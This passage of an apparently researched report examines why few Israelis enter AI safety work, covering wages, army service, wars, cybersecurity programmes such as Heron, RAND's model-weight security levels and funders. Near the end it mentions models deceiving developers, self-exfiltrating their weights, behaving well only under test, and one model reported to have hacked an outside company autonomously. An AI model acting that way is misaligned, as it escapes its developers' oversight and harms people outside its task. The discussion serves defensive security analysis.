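The gap varies with the month. In August the average tech wage was 33,478 shekels, according to Globes' *Average wage in Israel up 3.8% in September* (2026), which would raise the stipend's share to 45%. The share would have been 38% in March, when the average wage reached a record equivalent to $13,310, but that month was unusual, according to Ynetnews' *Average high-tech salary in Israel hits record $13,310 in March* (2026). The averages also include managers and salespeople, and the comparison ignores tax, pensions and company shares.

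The 15,000-shekel stipend would still be slightly more than the average wage across all Israeli jobs, which was 14,197 shekels in October. But it would be hard to accept for someone who took on a mortgage while earning twice as much.

Tech workers in other rich countries face a similar choice, but the exchange rate has made it worse in Israel. Most of the local groups' money comes from abroad, and a stipend set in dollars is worth fewer shekels than it used to be. The dollar averaged 3.7 shekels in 2024 and 3.45 in 2025, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength with Increase in GDP* (2026). By mid-2026 the dollar had lost almost a fifth of its 2024 value against the shekel, while tech wages had kept rising.

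Permanent jobs at local nonprofits also pay less than tech. EA Israel has an annual budget of about $220,000 and the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff. Even if it spent the whole budget on salaries, each full-time post would get about $8,000 (24,000 shekels) a month, roughly two-thirds of the average tech wage. Actual salaries must be lower, since the budget also covers events and other costs. But safety jobs at leading AI companies may pay more than ordinary tech work, so money is mainly an obstacle for people who are retraining or want to work for a nonprofit.

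If pay were the main problem, recruiting beginners should have become easier. Israel's tech sector had 392,000 jobs in September 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier, and Globes links the fall to AI tools that let companies manage with fewer junior programmers. In a count reported by CTech, jobs for people with little experience fell from 53% of demand for AI workers in 2023 to 31%. A graduate who can't find a first job gives up much less income by taking a stipend. There is no sign yet that such graduates are turning to alignment, although the groups publish so few numbers that a modest increase could go unnoticed.

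### The pull of startups

Shares in a startup can be worth more than the difference in wages. Buyers paid about $18.5 billion for 189 Israeli companies in 2025, an average of $98 million, excluding three huge deals approved in 2026. An employee who owned 0.1% of an average company would receive up to $98,000 from the sale, more than the pay lost during a year on the stipend. But many employees never receive anything. Founders start about 750 companies a year in Israel, far more than buyers acquire.

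Investors have become choosier as well. Startups raised $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up about 45% from a year before, but in 35% fewer funding rounds, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli tech sees bigger funding rounds, fewer deals* (2026). Repeat founders raised 39% of the rounds, up from 34% in 2025. This should make founding a startup less tempting for a beginner, though a job at a well-funded one may be more tempting. Core AI companies, which are the most likely to want people who could do alignment research, received 35% of all investment in 2025.

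Startups can also attract people whose altruism might otherwise lead them into AI safety. One member of EA Israel spent 2022 looking for a venture that would do a lot of good, then founded an ordinary company and planned to donate most of the profits. By the end of the year it had raised its first money and was hiring. Yovel Rom, who was trying to get into AI safety research, already worked at a medical startup. Rom had found a way to diagnose diabetes from pictures of the retina and estimated that wide use in the United States could save 200,000 years of healthy life annually. The estimate is probably optimistic, but it gives anyone who believes it a good reason to stay at the startup.

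High pay also makes donating a serious alternative to changing careers. An engineer on the average tech wage who donated 10% of it would give about 3,500 shekels a month, so four or five such donors could fund one $5,000 stipend. Donating could be the better choice for an engineer who would make a mediocre researcher.

### Where would a recruit work?

Yonatan Cale, a member of ALTER's board, tried AI safety research and then took what he called a "zero-impact tech job". When a reader asked whether the salary had motivated the decision, Cale replied in *Yonatan Cale's Shortform* that the main reason was that he had failed to have enough direct impact. He had been working almost alone on vague projects during the Covid pandemic, with unclear progress, and described this as "bad for my mental health". Then a friend invited him to join a company. He asked for a two-week trial, enjoyed it and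 stayed.

This is only one person's experience, and Cale wrote about it after making the decision, but it fits the job market. A company could offer him colleagues, defined tasks and a chance to find out in two weeks whether he liked the work. Anyone who wanted to do alignment research in Israel had to arrange all of that for themselves.

Almost no employers in Israel hire for alignment work. ALTER advertised one mathematical job in 2022, and Kosoy's team later looked for a third member. Israeli tech companies had 18,340 vacancies in December 2025, and a count published in CTech put open AI positions at 2,434. Even if AI security companies hired ten people for safety research, there would still be hundreds of other AI openings for each of those jobs.

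Training more people would not solve this on its own. At the end of 2024, ALTER said its support for the local community was going slowly because of the war and "insufficient funding" for promising safety researchers. Someone could finish a reading group, complete a project and then find no job they could take without leaving Israel.

In most countries, including Poland and Brazil, few engineers and researchers move into alignment, because the main alignment employers are in a handful of American and British cities. Israel differs mainly in how many other employers compete for the same people.

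### Would they have to leave Israel?

Moving abroad is hard, especially for people with children or elderly parents, but many Israeli tech workers do it. According to the Israel Innovation Authority, an average of 610 a month left for the long term (at least nine months of the following year) in the summer of 2022, 867 in 2023 and 944 in 2024. The authority describes the last rise as 14%, but these figures give 9%. It estimates that fewer left in 2025, though still more than before the war.

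In a survey of employers, 35% of tech companies reported more requests from employees to move abroad in the second half of 2025, and 19% reported that more employees had actually moved. Hundreds of people a month are willing to emigrate for other reasons, so unwillingness to emigrate can't explain why so few Israelis do alignment research.

The terms of relocation may matter more. Private Israeli tech companies had 38% of their employees abroad in March 2026, up from 31% in 2019, so an engineer can often relocate without changing employer. A trainee in AI safety may have to go abroad for three months with no promise of a job afterwards. A single person with savings can take that risk much more easily than a parent can.

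When a researcher leaves Israel to work on alignment, the Israeli groups lose a possible teacher. Barak's work at OpenAI may do more for AI safety than a reading group in Tel Aviv would, but newcomers in Israel can't ask him for a job or get weekly help from him on a project.

### Does army service delay research careers?

Compulsory military service is one cause that most countries don't share. Israelis who enter university at 21 or older start about three years later than students who go straight from school. Ziv Katzir, who heads the national programme for AI infrastructure at the Innovation Authority, told CTech that the specialists AI companies need must have 10 to 12 years of training and then three years of work. Someone who starts at 21 would therefore reach that level between the ages of 34 and 36, compared with 31 to 33 without army service.

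Three years alone seem unlikely to deter many people. They may mainly affect when recruiters can reach people. Effective altruists usually rely on student groups and on students with time to explore. Gidon and Sella made students their top priority, but one of them acknowledged in a reply to a reader that formal student groups were less common and less popular in Israel than in many other countries. An older student is more likely to already have a job or a family by the time an alignment group offers a course.

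The delay is not the same for everyone. The army also has a programme that combines service with research for a master's degree, one of the measures Katzir listed for increasing the supply of AI researchers. Its graduates leave the army with research experience, so they could be excellent recruits for alignment, but AI companies will want them too.

### From the army to a first job

Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, is the best known of several technology units. The army tests teenagers before it drafts them, usually at 18, and these units use further exams and interviews to choose from the strongest candidates. They look for people who learn quickly, because hardly any recruit has a degree. After an intensive course of several months, recruits work on real intelligence or software problems in small teams, often under commanders only a few years older.

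Many leave the army in their early twenties with experience that civilian graduates lack. Their former teammates and commanders already work in technology companies, can vouch for them, and know which teams are hiring. These contacts are especially valuable because they know how good a veteran is, while secrecy prevents the veteran from showing employers much of what they did in the army.

The network also helps people found companies. The 8200 Alumni Association has a startup accelerator, which gives young companies advice and contacts. In July 2024 it launched a special group for wartime startups, according to an item on CTech's *Eat ID*. A veteran starting a security company can find advisers who have done it before, but for an alignment project there are Mentaleap, ALTER and perhaps a few dozen active people.

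Demand also draws veterans toward cybersecurity. Cybersecurity jobs in Israel rose by 9% in 2023 and 2024, while fields such as data analysis and life sciences shrank by 7% to 9.5%, according to Ynetnews' *Israel’s high-tech sector faces first employment slump in a decade*. Investment in cybersecurity companies more than doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier.

This explains why veterans go into security, but not why so few go on to alignment. Members of a network pass on the jobs they know about. Mentaleap's early participants included information security specialists, so people with this background can become interested in alignment. One who had a good alignment job could recruit former teammates, as startup founders do, but Israel has few such jobs, so this has had little chance to happen. Nobody has published figures on how many Unit 8200 veterans work in AI safety, so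 the network's effect is mostly inferred.

### The proposal for a climate team in Unit 8200

In 2022, Shay Ben Moshe tried to find a new use for the army's skills before soldiers took them into the job market. Ben Moshe worked with Unit 8200 on a plan for a new team that would use the unit's particular strengths to help limit climate change. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and Ben Moshe's two-sentence account in the appendix to EA Israel's annual report doesn't give a reason.

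Several explanations are possible. A commander who lends good people to another cause has fewer left for the intelligence unit's military tasks. It may also have been hard to find a climate problem that signals intelligence could help with. Or the plan may have depended on one supportive officer who moved to another post.

Climate change is much easier to explain to an army than the alignment of future AI systems, and many governments already treat it as a priority. If a volunteer with a willing contact could not set up a climate team, an alignment team would probably be even harder to set up, unless it dealt with the safety of AI systems that the army itself uses. A group with few staff would do better to approach veterans as they leave the army, when they can choose their own work.

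Ben Moshe kept looking for a project, worked as a software consultant for an online archive of scientific papers, and gave career advice to other EA Israel members. It is not publicly known whether Ben Moshe ever moved into technical AI safety.

### What the wars did to the groups

At the end of 2023, ALTER reported that the AI safety reading group and the co-working day, which had been going well, were on hold because of the war that began in October and "current logistical issues". EA Israel and members of the AI safety group had also been discussing an education project on cybersecurity and AI safety. ALTER's work with the Israeli government on biological weapons, infectious disease and iodised salt had almost stopped because officials were occupied with the war.

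In mid-2024, ALTER described a "chaotic environment" but said it was still cultivating local groups and people interested in AI safety. It had planned to attend an international conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, but dropped the plan because of the conference's location and because its original flight from Israel was cancelled.

Cancelled flights matter more to a small community than to a large one. Before the war, foreign visitors hosted many of EA Israel's events on particular causes, and members regularly flew to conferences abroad. Video calls can replace a lecture, but newcomers who meet a working researcher in person can ask about jobs, money and whether they are good enough.

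Reserve duty took people away from their jobs and presumably from the groups as well. None of the groups has published how many of its members the army called up. The effect could have been large, because two absences would have removed more than a quarter of Mentaleap's seven permanent members. EA Israel's followers also tended to be young and male, so they were probably more likely than the average worker to be called up.

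The war is a better explanation for why the co-working day stopped than for why it had still not resumed by the end of 2024. The number of reading sessions Mentaleap held suggests that people could meet about AI safety for at least part of that time. A group could recover if its organiser kept calling meetings, but the co-working day may not have recovered because it depended on an office and two nonprofits with other worries.

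War also changed how people wanted to use their money and attention. When Cale explained why he had changed jobs, he was considering whether to spend some of his earnings on "fixing things in Israel" or to leave first and take care of people close to him. Such local emergencies compete directly with a movement concerned with a future risk to everybody.

War with Iran began on 28 February 2026, a few weeks after EA Israel's January conference. The Bank of Israel reported that absence from work because of reserve duty rose sharply in March, then fell to 0.5% in May. No public account describes what the AI safety groups did during those weeks or whether they cancelled any meetings. EA Israel was planning its next conference by the middle of the year, so this war does not seem to have stopped its work for as long as the previous war stopped the co-working days.

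Security problems may also affect a group's funding. EA Israel failed to get dedicated funding for the January conference and thought the security situation was the most likely reason, though it did not report any explanation from the funder.

### Does the same training make Israelis better suited to safety work?

The training that leads people elsewhere is also the argument for recruiting in Israel. Veterans of the technology units have spent years working out how unfamiliar systems behave, often while an intelligent opponent tries to mislead them. Researchers who test AI models need similar habits, because a model may behave well only when it seems to be in a test. Yona's comparison between reverse engineering and interpretability is a more specific version of this argument, and the paper on repeated words shows that the approach can produce a useful result.

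Mandelbaum goes further, arguing in CTech that Israel is "firmly at the frontier" of AI security and computer vision. He invests in Israeli startups, so he has a reason to be enthusiastic. Israel's density of AI specialists and the growth of its cybersecurity sector support part of his claim, but neither shows that Israelis are better than others at research meant to prevent catastrophe.

The advantage also applies only to some kinds of alignment work, and is strongest where the work involves taking a system apart or attacking it. A few years in a military software team would do little to prepare somebody to work on Kosoy's theorems. Katzir told CTech that an AI researcher is "first and foremost a scientist, not just a developer". The Innovation Authority accordingly wants to retrain physicists, chemists and mathematicians for AI companies, and some of them could be better candidates for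 mathematical alignment than a talented hacker.

The veterans best suited to finding flaws in AI models are expensive and hard to recruit because they are also the ones security companies most want to hire. Those companies can offer a salary, shares and the chance to work with old friends. An alignment group would need to offer at least a paid post and a capable colleague, and for most of the past five years the Israeli groups have had neither.

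## Is cybersecurity a better way into AI safety for Israelis?

Cybersecurity is probably a better way into AI safety for Israelis who already work in the field. They can use their existing skills, keep their salaries and start on an AI problem without years of retraining. Two Israeli companies now do security work for leading AI developers, and EA Israel's experiment in training security specialists seems to have grown into an international programme called Heron. But nobody has published how many people these efforts have moved into AI safety, and protecting a model from theft doesn't improve the model's goals.

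### Why a stolen model is a safety problem

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and knows the model's basic design can run it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close a dangerous user's account. These safeguards don't apply to a thief who has a copy. The thief can also remove the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, much as Himelstein and colleagues did when they looked for hidden biases.

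*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes the risk of theft in detail. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words. A small criminal group that stole the weights could therefore use a model that only a few companies could afford to build.

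The weights are also easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's design, and many employees need to know it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing someone copying them. Most employees can use the model through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. But customers expect to reach the model online at any time, so the company can't protect the weights by taking it offline.

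By 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND cited leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It left out models that developers release openly, since there is no point in guarding something anyone can download. Open releases also limit what security can achieve. If another developer releases an equally capable open model six months later, perfect protection of the first model will have delayed public access to those capabilities by six months.

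### What the five security levels mean

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, and defines five security levels.

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises five levels of security. A company at level 1 can stop only amateurs. At level 3 it can stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees, and at level 5 it can withstand a state that has made it a priority target.

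The levels give companies and outsiders a common vocabulary. A developer might promise to reach level 3 before training a model with certain dangerous abilities, and a government could then ask whether it had.

RAND's list of attacks is better supported than its estimates of who could carry them out. Before including a method, the researchers wanted evidence that someone had used it, or agreement among experts that it was likely or already in secret use. The estimates were rounded averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

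### How practice has changed since 2024

According to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), many leading AI companies now use the security standard that grew out of this work. RAND is describing its own influence, but the FAR.AI speaker also assumed that most of the audience had read the 2024 report. The speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, but expected companies to increasingly keep weights only in data centres.

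RAND has since advised the US government and AI companies on building data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which RAND had earlier set aside as harder to protect. The paper lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

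AI could also make attackers more capable. In July 2026 Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, thought that AI models able to break into a whole business network without a skilled person directing them could be widely available within a year. RAND's levels assume that amateurs can do much less than criminal gangs, and gangs less than states. A company that could keep out amateurs in 2024 might not be able to once they have such a model.

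### Did the report's authors come from EA Israel?

Nevo, Dan Lahav and Yogev Bar-On, three of the report's six authors, are part of the Israeli AI security scene. Lahav runs Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when the report came out. Bar-On was then at RAND and now runs a startup called Attestable.

Nevo almost certainly helped to lead EA Israel. According to his lecturer biography on edX, *Sella Nevo*, he co-founded a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to have an impact, and taught applied ethics at Tel Aviv University. EA Israel set up an ethics course at that university and supported the founding of a career-advice organisation, and one of the two people who wrote its 2020 strategy was called Sella. If this was Nevo, he helped plan the group's recruiting before leading one of the best-known reports in AI security.

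However, EA Israel deserves little credit for Nevo's wish to do good. He traces it to when he was 13, when he visited a lonely Holocaust survivor and realised he had done something that mattered that day.

There is less evidence about the other two, Lahav and Bar-On. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reported in December 2023 that Lahav, Nevo and their three co-authors on an interim version were "strongly connected to the EA community". It quoted Nevo's profile on an effective altruist website but gave no details about Lahav. Bar-On did not co-author that version. No public source connects Lahav or Bar-On with EA Israel.

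Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably met some. This is plausible, and it means that knowing effective altruists is weak evidence of having been recruited by them.

### EA Israel's security pilot

In 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $139,228 to EA Israel for "a pilot program for information security talent development". It classed the grant as work on potential risks from advanced AI. The sum was equal to almost two-thirds of EA Israel's annual budget in 2026. At the end of 2024, ALTER welcomed the programme and hoped to help its participants find "useful career paths".

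Neither EA Israel nor its funder seems to have published what the pilot taught, how it chose participants, how many took part or what jobs they found. Without that information, it is impossible to say whether the money was well spent.

The pilot probably continued as Heron. EA Israel advertised for someone to manage a "Heron Program for AI Cybersecurity", and Open Philanthropy supported Heron's launch. By December 2025 Heron's director was Ezra Hausdorff, who had been EA Israel's chief executive. Nobody has publicly called Heron the pilot's successor, but the two share a subject, funder and leader, so any other explanation is unlikely. If so, EA Israel produced a lasting programme, and perhaps lost a second chief executive to a project that began in its own community.

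### The Heron fellowship

Heron has at least one Israeli founder, Asher Brass. Brass was a cybersecurity officer in Unit 8200 and a senior researcher at the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, then led a team at a startup that protects medical devices. According to the AI Security Forum's *Speakers*, Brass later joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to work on policy for computing power, and became a fellow at ALTER. Recruiters in Israel hope for this kind of career change, though it is unclear why Brass made it.

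Heron's fellowship lets people try the work before changing jobs. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month remote programme in which small teams work with expert advisers and aim to produce a paper, a technical report or open-source software. Fellows need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but don't need experience with AI. They work 8 to 30 hours a week and can use shared offices in London, Tel Aviv or San Francisco.

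The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Security Fellowship*, a second notice for the same programme, lists projects on the security of AI infrastructure, attacks on models and technical aspects of AI governance. Heron runs the programme with Apart Research, which organised the interpretability hackathon that Itay Yona helped to host. On Heron AI Security's application form, applicants rank three projects, describe their skills, submit a sample of their work and state how many hours they can realistically spare. The form has no questions about whether they are effective altruists or worry about human extinction.

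Fellows receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. The notices don't give the number of stages, but suppose there are four and each pays the maximum. Someone who worked eight hours a week for 17 weeks would earn

$$\frac{4 \times 2{,}000}{8 \times 17} \approx \$59 \text{ an hour},$$

while someone who worked 30 hours a week would earn about $16. The stipend is therefore a reasonable supplement to a salary but a poor replacement for one.

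Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, offers a full-time, four-month fellowship for people who can leave their jobs. It pays $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *AI Security Fellow*. That is well above the average Israeli tech wage, but the advertised locations are in Britain, Canada and the United States, so an Israeli would probably have to move.

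Applications for Heron's fellowship closed around the start of 2026, so that round has probably finished. Heron does not seem to have published how many people took part, how many were Israeli or what they did next. The fellowship's online format may reduce its value to the local community, since an Israeli fellow on a team spread across three countries gains few new colleagues in Israel.

### The security forum in Tel Aviv

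Heron has done more to bring people together in person through the AI Security Forum, which it co-ran at Tel Aviv University on 10 December 2025. About 200 people attended, according to the AI Security Forum. The event covered one specialised subject but drew nearly as many people as EA Israel's national conference on all its causes did the following month, though some of the 200 came from abroad.

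The forum took place during Cyber Week, a conference that drew 4,500 people by its own count. This let the forum's organisers reach security specialists already gathered there. But even if everyone at the forum also attended Cyber Week, they made up less than 5% of its participants.

The Blavatnik ICRC, the university centre that runs Cyber Week, reported that the June 2025 war with Iran forced it to postpone the event until December. The forum may have lost some of its guests because of the delay. Only three of the nine people named in an early list of sessions were among the 20 speakers in December. The missing six included the two due to speak about AI systems escaping human control.

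Yona was also a speaker, listed under Mentaleap, so the group still had some public presence after its grant was due to end. The forum's biography of Yona gave the community's size as more than 300 people, compared with 500 in that year's funding appeal.

### What do Irregular and Attestable do?

Irregular looks for weaknesses in AI systems before criminals or hostile states can exploit them. Its founders, Lahav and Omer Nevo, are interested in both ordinary technical flaws and how models behave. The company has raised $80 million and works with the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Israel Headline News' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI, the Israeli company seeking to shield us*, a summary of a Ynetnews profile.

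This money matters for recruitment because it lets Irregular offer permanent jobs in Israel. In 2026 it advertised on Effective Altruism's job board for a security engineer, in Tel Aviv or San Francisco, to help build security systems for advanced AI research facilities. Irregular has also used the board to invite general applications, so it evidently thinks some effective altruists have the skills it needs.

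Attestable is younger and smaller. Bar-On's biography for the forum describes it as an early-stage startup developing "integrity solutions for AI". In security, integrity means that nobody has secretly altered a system. An attacker who plants hidden behaviour in a model doesn't need to steal anything, so measures against theft may not help. RAND's 2024 report acknowledged this problem but left it out of its scope.

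Omer Nevo's biography lists national security work, an earlier startup and Google, and Bar-On's lists RAND. Neither mentions effective altruism, though short professional biographies rarely would. Lahav is therefore the only founder of the two companies with a publicly reported connection to the movement.

In CTech, the venture investor Yonatan Mandelbaum calls AI safety "a cousin of AI security" and considers both companies part of it. Many other Israeli firms use the word "security" for work with a much weaker connection to catastrophic risk. For example, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists *Student, AI Security Researcher*, an internship at the commercial cybersecurity company Radware, under AI safety and policy. The intern would design AI agents to detect attacks on networks and language models. This work is useful and could teach relevant skills, but counting every such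 job as AI safety would greatly exaggerate the field's growth.

### Why security suits Israeli recruits

The EA Forum's *Information security* lists a 2019 article by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser on security careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks. Israel's advantage is the number of people who could follow that advice. It had more than 500 active cybersecurity companies, according to JNS's *Israel’s cybersecurity sector surges, funding at 40% of US counterpart* (2025). One recruit from every tenth company would make about 50 people, several times the number of EA Israel members who seem to have been involved in AI safety in 2022.

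Cybersecurity professionals already know how attackers get into networks, steal passwords and bribe employees. Someone who has protected a bank's data can use much of that knowledge to protect an AI company's model weights. They still have to learn how developers train and run models, but they don't need to prove an original theorem to get hired.

Security work also avoids the isolation that helped drive Yonatan Cale out of AI safety research. If a job at Irregular goes badly, an engineer can return to an ordinary security company without having to explain a long period outside the field.

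Recruits do not need to share the movement's beliefs either. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Tantum Collins argues that information security is a rare AI issue that unites everyone. An engineer who thinks it is silly to worry about human extinction can still agree that a foreign intelligence service should not be able to steal a model that helps people make weapons.

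VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reported critics' complaint that effective altruism's focus on existential risk drew attention from present dangers, including "traditional cybersecurity". Programmes like Heron partly answer this criticism by putting effective altruist money into cybersecurity, since better security protects companies against current crime as well as future disasters. VentureBeat's reporter also argued that the public should know what people in AI security believe, because those people influence policy. Recruiters can respect this by telling applicants who pays for a programme and why, without requiring them to agree.

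### Would these people have worked on alignment instead?

Security could take people away from alignment, but probably not many. Heron recruits experienced professionals who don't need to know anything about AI, and most of them would otherwise have stayed in ordinary cybersecurity.

The risk is greater for people who could do either cybersecurity or interpretability. If a programme offered someone like Yona a good salary to protect data centres, interpretability might lose a rarer kind of researcher. Heron could reduce this risk by telling fellows about interpretability and introducing the most interested to people who work on it.

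Ordinary companies may be stronger competitors for talent than alignment groups. In November 2026 the American company Vanta agreed to buy Pillar, an Israeli startup that tests and monitors AI agents, for $150 million, according to CTech's *Cybersecurity*. Pillar had a little over 20 employees, so the price was about $7 million per employee. A few such sales could persuade a talented engineer that the best use of AI security skills is to found a company and sell it.

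On the same day, CTech reported that Axonius, another cybersecurity company, had called 46 employees in Israel to pre-dismissal hearings as part of a reorganisation around AI-driven software development. Some of them may be easier to recruit than people in secure jobs, but the shift to AI-driven development could eventually reduce demand for the skills that make them attractive recruits.

### Do AI companies need help to protect their own property?

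AI companies have a commercial reason to protect models that cost so much to build, so a donor who funds training for their security staff may be paying for something the companies would have bought anyway. If fewer rivals can copy their work, the companies benefit and may feel freer to build more powerful models.

RAND said in 2024 that security on the usual commercial path would fall well short of what future models might need. If a company's model weights are stolen, the company loses money, but if a terrorist uses them to make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on other people. The company therefore has too little reason to spend as much on security as the public would want. The gap is probably largest at the highest security levels, where protection is expensive and can slow researchers down.

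This argument justifies some kinds of security work better than others. Preventing a state from stealing a model that could help make a pathogen has a clear public benefit, while protecting a technique that makes a chatbot cheaper may only preserve one company's lead. In its 2026 work on algorithmic insights, RAND raises both concerns, warning that leaks could "erode technological leads" and, in some cases, make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. A recruit who cares about catastrophic risk should ask what an employer is protecting and from whom.

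### Security against the model itself

The most serious objection is that security doesn't determine what a model tries to do. A company could reach level 5, keep out every spy and still train a model that deceives its developers. Lahav and Nevo argue in *The AI Security Landscape* that security prevents attackers from bypassing a model's safety measures. That helps only if those measures work.

But the same defences can restrict a dangerous model. Ajay Karpur, another of the RAND authors, now directs grants for AI security at Longview, a philanthropic organisation. Longview's page on him, *Ajay Karpur*, defines the field as preventing the "theft, sabotage, and self-exfiltration" of advanced AI systems. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. A company can make copying the weights harder for both the model and a human thief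 by restricting access to them and limiting how much data can leave its network.

In July 2026 Nevo said that a leading AI model had "autonomously" hacked an outside company that week to achieve its goals. Security specialists can investigate how a model did this, close the route it used and design barriers against future attacks, even if they don't understand why the model attacked.

Security offers only limited protection against a misaligned model. A model that writes software or runs experiments for its developer already has some of an employee's access, and disloyal employees are among the hardest threats to stop. The model may also become better at finding security weaknesses than the people who designed the defenses. In that case, security could delay a disaster or reveal misalignment early, but researchers would still have to solve alignment.

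An Israeli security engineer with no particular talent for machine learning can therefore do useful work by strengthening such barriers. One who is good at both fields and willing to accept less certain work may be more valuable in interpretability, where far fewer people have the right skills.

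## Who pays for the groups, and how does the money shape them?

Foreign organisations pay for nearly all of this work, and most of them have ties to effective altruism. EA Israel depends on one grant programme. Roughly three-quarters of the grant money that ALTER had kept by the end of 2023 came from a single donor, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded Skype. There is no sign that any funder has told the groups what to say. But funders have been more willing to fund mathematics, policy and security than help for newcomers in Israel, which has affected what the groups do.

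### How the funders decide

The EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund collect money from many donors and let a few fund managers choose the grants. The Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that strengthen the movement, usually with modest sums. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May-August 2021* (2021) reports 42 grants worth $1.7 million, an average of about $40,000. The fund also gave ALTER its first startup money. According to EA Israel, in 2022 the fund paid for Edo Arad's full-time research post there and shared the cost of the Maximum Impact pilot with a private Israeli donor.

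The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on dangers to humanity's future, often by individuals. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $80,000 for David Manheim's own research, a year before he announced ALTER. A later grant covered his salary and some of ALTER's startup costs for six months. The fund also gave Mentaleap $40,000 over 18 months. That is about $2,200 a month, roughly a fifth of an average Israeli tech salary at 2026 rates, and too little to pay even a half-time organiser at market rates. Yona used the grant for conference travel, events and early research.

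Mentaleap's grant was probably hard to get. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had accepted 37.4% of applications since January 2022. Over the next 11 months, the acceptance rate fell to 19.3% and average monthly spending fell from about $760,000 to $490,000, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The grant seems to have begun around March 2024, so Yona probably applied when the fund was rejecting about four in five applications.

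The Centre for Effective Altruism is the natural funder for EA Israel because it funds community-building itself and can pay an organiser's salary without expecting a research paper in return. But EA Israel has no other funder to turn to if the centre changes its priorities, as it did when it stopped paying for members' travel to conferences.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, employs its own staff to choose grants. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Israel it has supported student organisers at Tel Aviv University, EA Israel's information security pilot and, since 2025, ALTER's work on AI policy.

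### One enthusiast can be enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away Tallinn's money through an unusual procedure. A panel of "recommenders" estimates how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar. A recommender might think a group's first $50,000 would keep it open, while the next $50,000 would do only half as much good. A computer program takes the recommenders in turn and assigns the next slice of each one's money to the applicant where that person thinks it would then do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates. Tallinn decides how much to trust each recommender and can adjust the final sums.

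This procedure favours applicants that excite at least one person over those that everybody mildly likes, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) explained when it awarded ALTER $400,000. ALTER's next main-round award depended on that preference. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $82,000 for ALTER, all of it from a three-person panel that looks for ways AI could strengthen freedom. The other nine recommenders assigned it nothing, as did a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views.

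The $82,000 also included no new money that ALTER could spend without finding other donors. ALTER had already received $60,000 of it as a speculation grant, which trusted advisers can approve quickly, before the main round. The other $22,000 was a matching pledge: Tallinn would give a dollar for every dollar that ALTER raised elsewhere by 31 March 2026. The fund hopes that such pledges will make groups less dependent on it, and its algorithm gave applicants a better score for accepting them.

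Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund also rarely reach the main round without a speculation grant. The fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. That percentage excludes applications that were never evaluated, so it is not the share of all applicants who receive a speculation grant.

Lightspeed Grants began in 2023 as a spinoff of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with separate evaluators but much of the same money. It was meant to answer applicants faster, within 60 days, or 14 if they asked for a quick decision. A main round at the older fund takes six to eight months, and a small group can run out of cash in that time.

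These funders also fund each other. In late 2023 Tallinn gave about $762,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $405,000 to three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). A group with grants from four bodies may therefore rely partly on the same donor.

### What ALTER received by the end of 2023

| Grant | Awarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund, 2021–22 | Over $150,000 | Over $150,000 |
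| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $320,000 | About $107,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants and Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023 | $339,900 | $339,900 |
| Total | Over $1,209,900 | About $1 million |

The funders' own pages confirm the last two awards, which total $739,900 and came from Tallinn's money. The other two figures come from the EA Forum entry on ALTER, which Manheim last edited in May 2024. The entry's sources for the first row include the $80,000 for Manheim's research, so not all of that money went to the organisation. The FTX figure may leave out a separate grant for hiring a mathematician.

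The 2023 award is easy to count twice because sources attribute the money differently, though the total is the same in each case. ALTER described the award as $316,900 from Lightspeed and $23,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's table lists both sums under Lightspeed, as a first and second instalment. The EA Forum entry gives $423,000 for the fund because it adds the $23,000 to the fund's $400,000 from 2022.

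### The collapse of FTX

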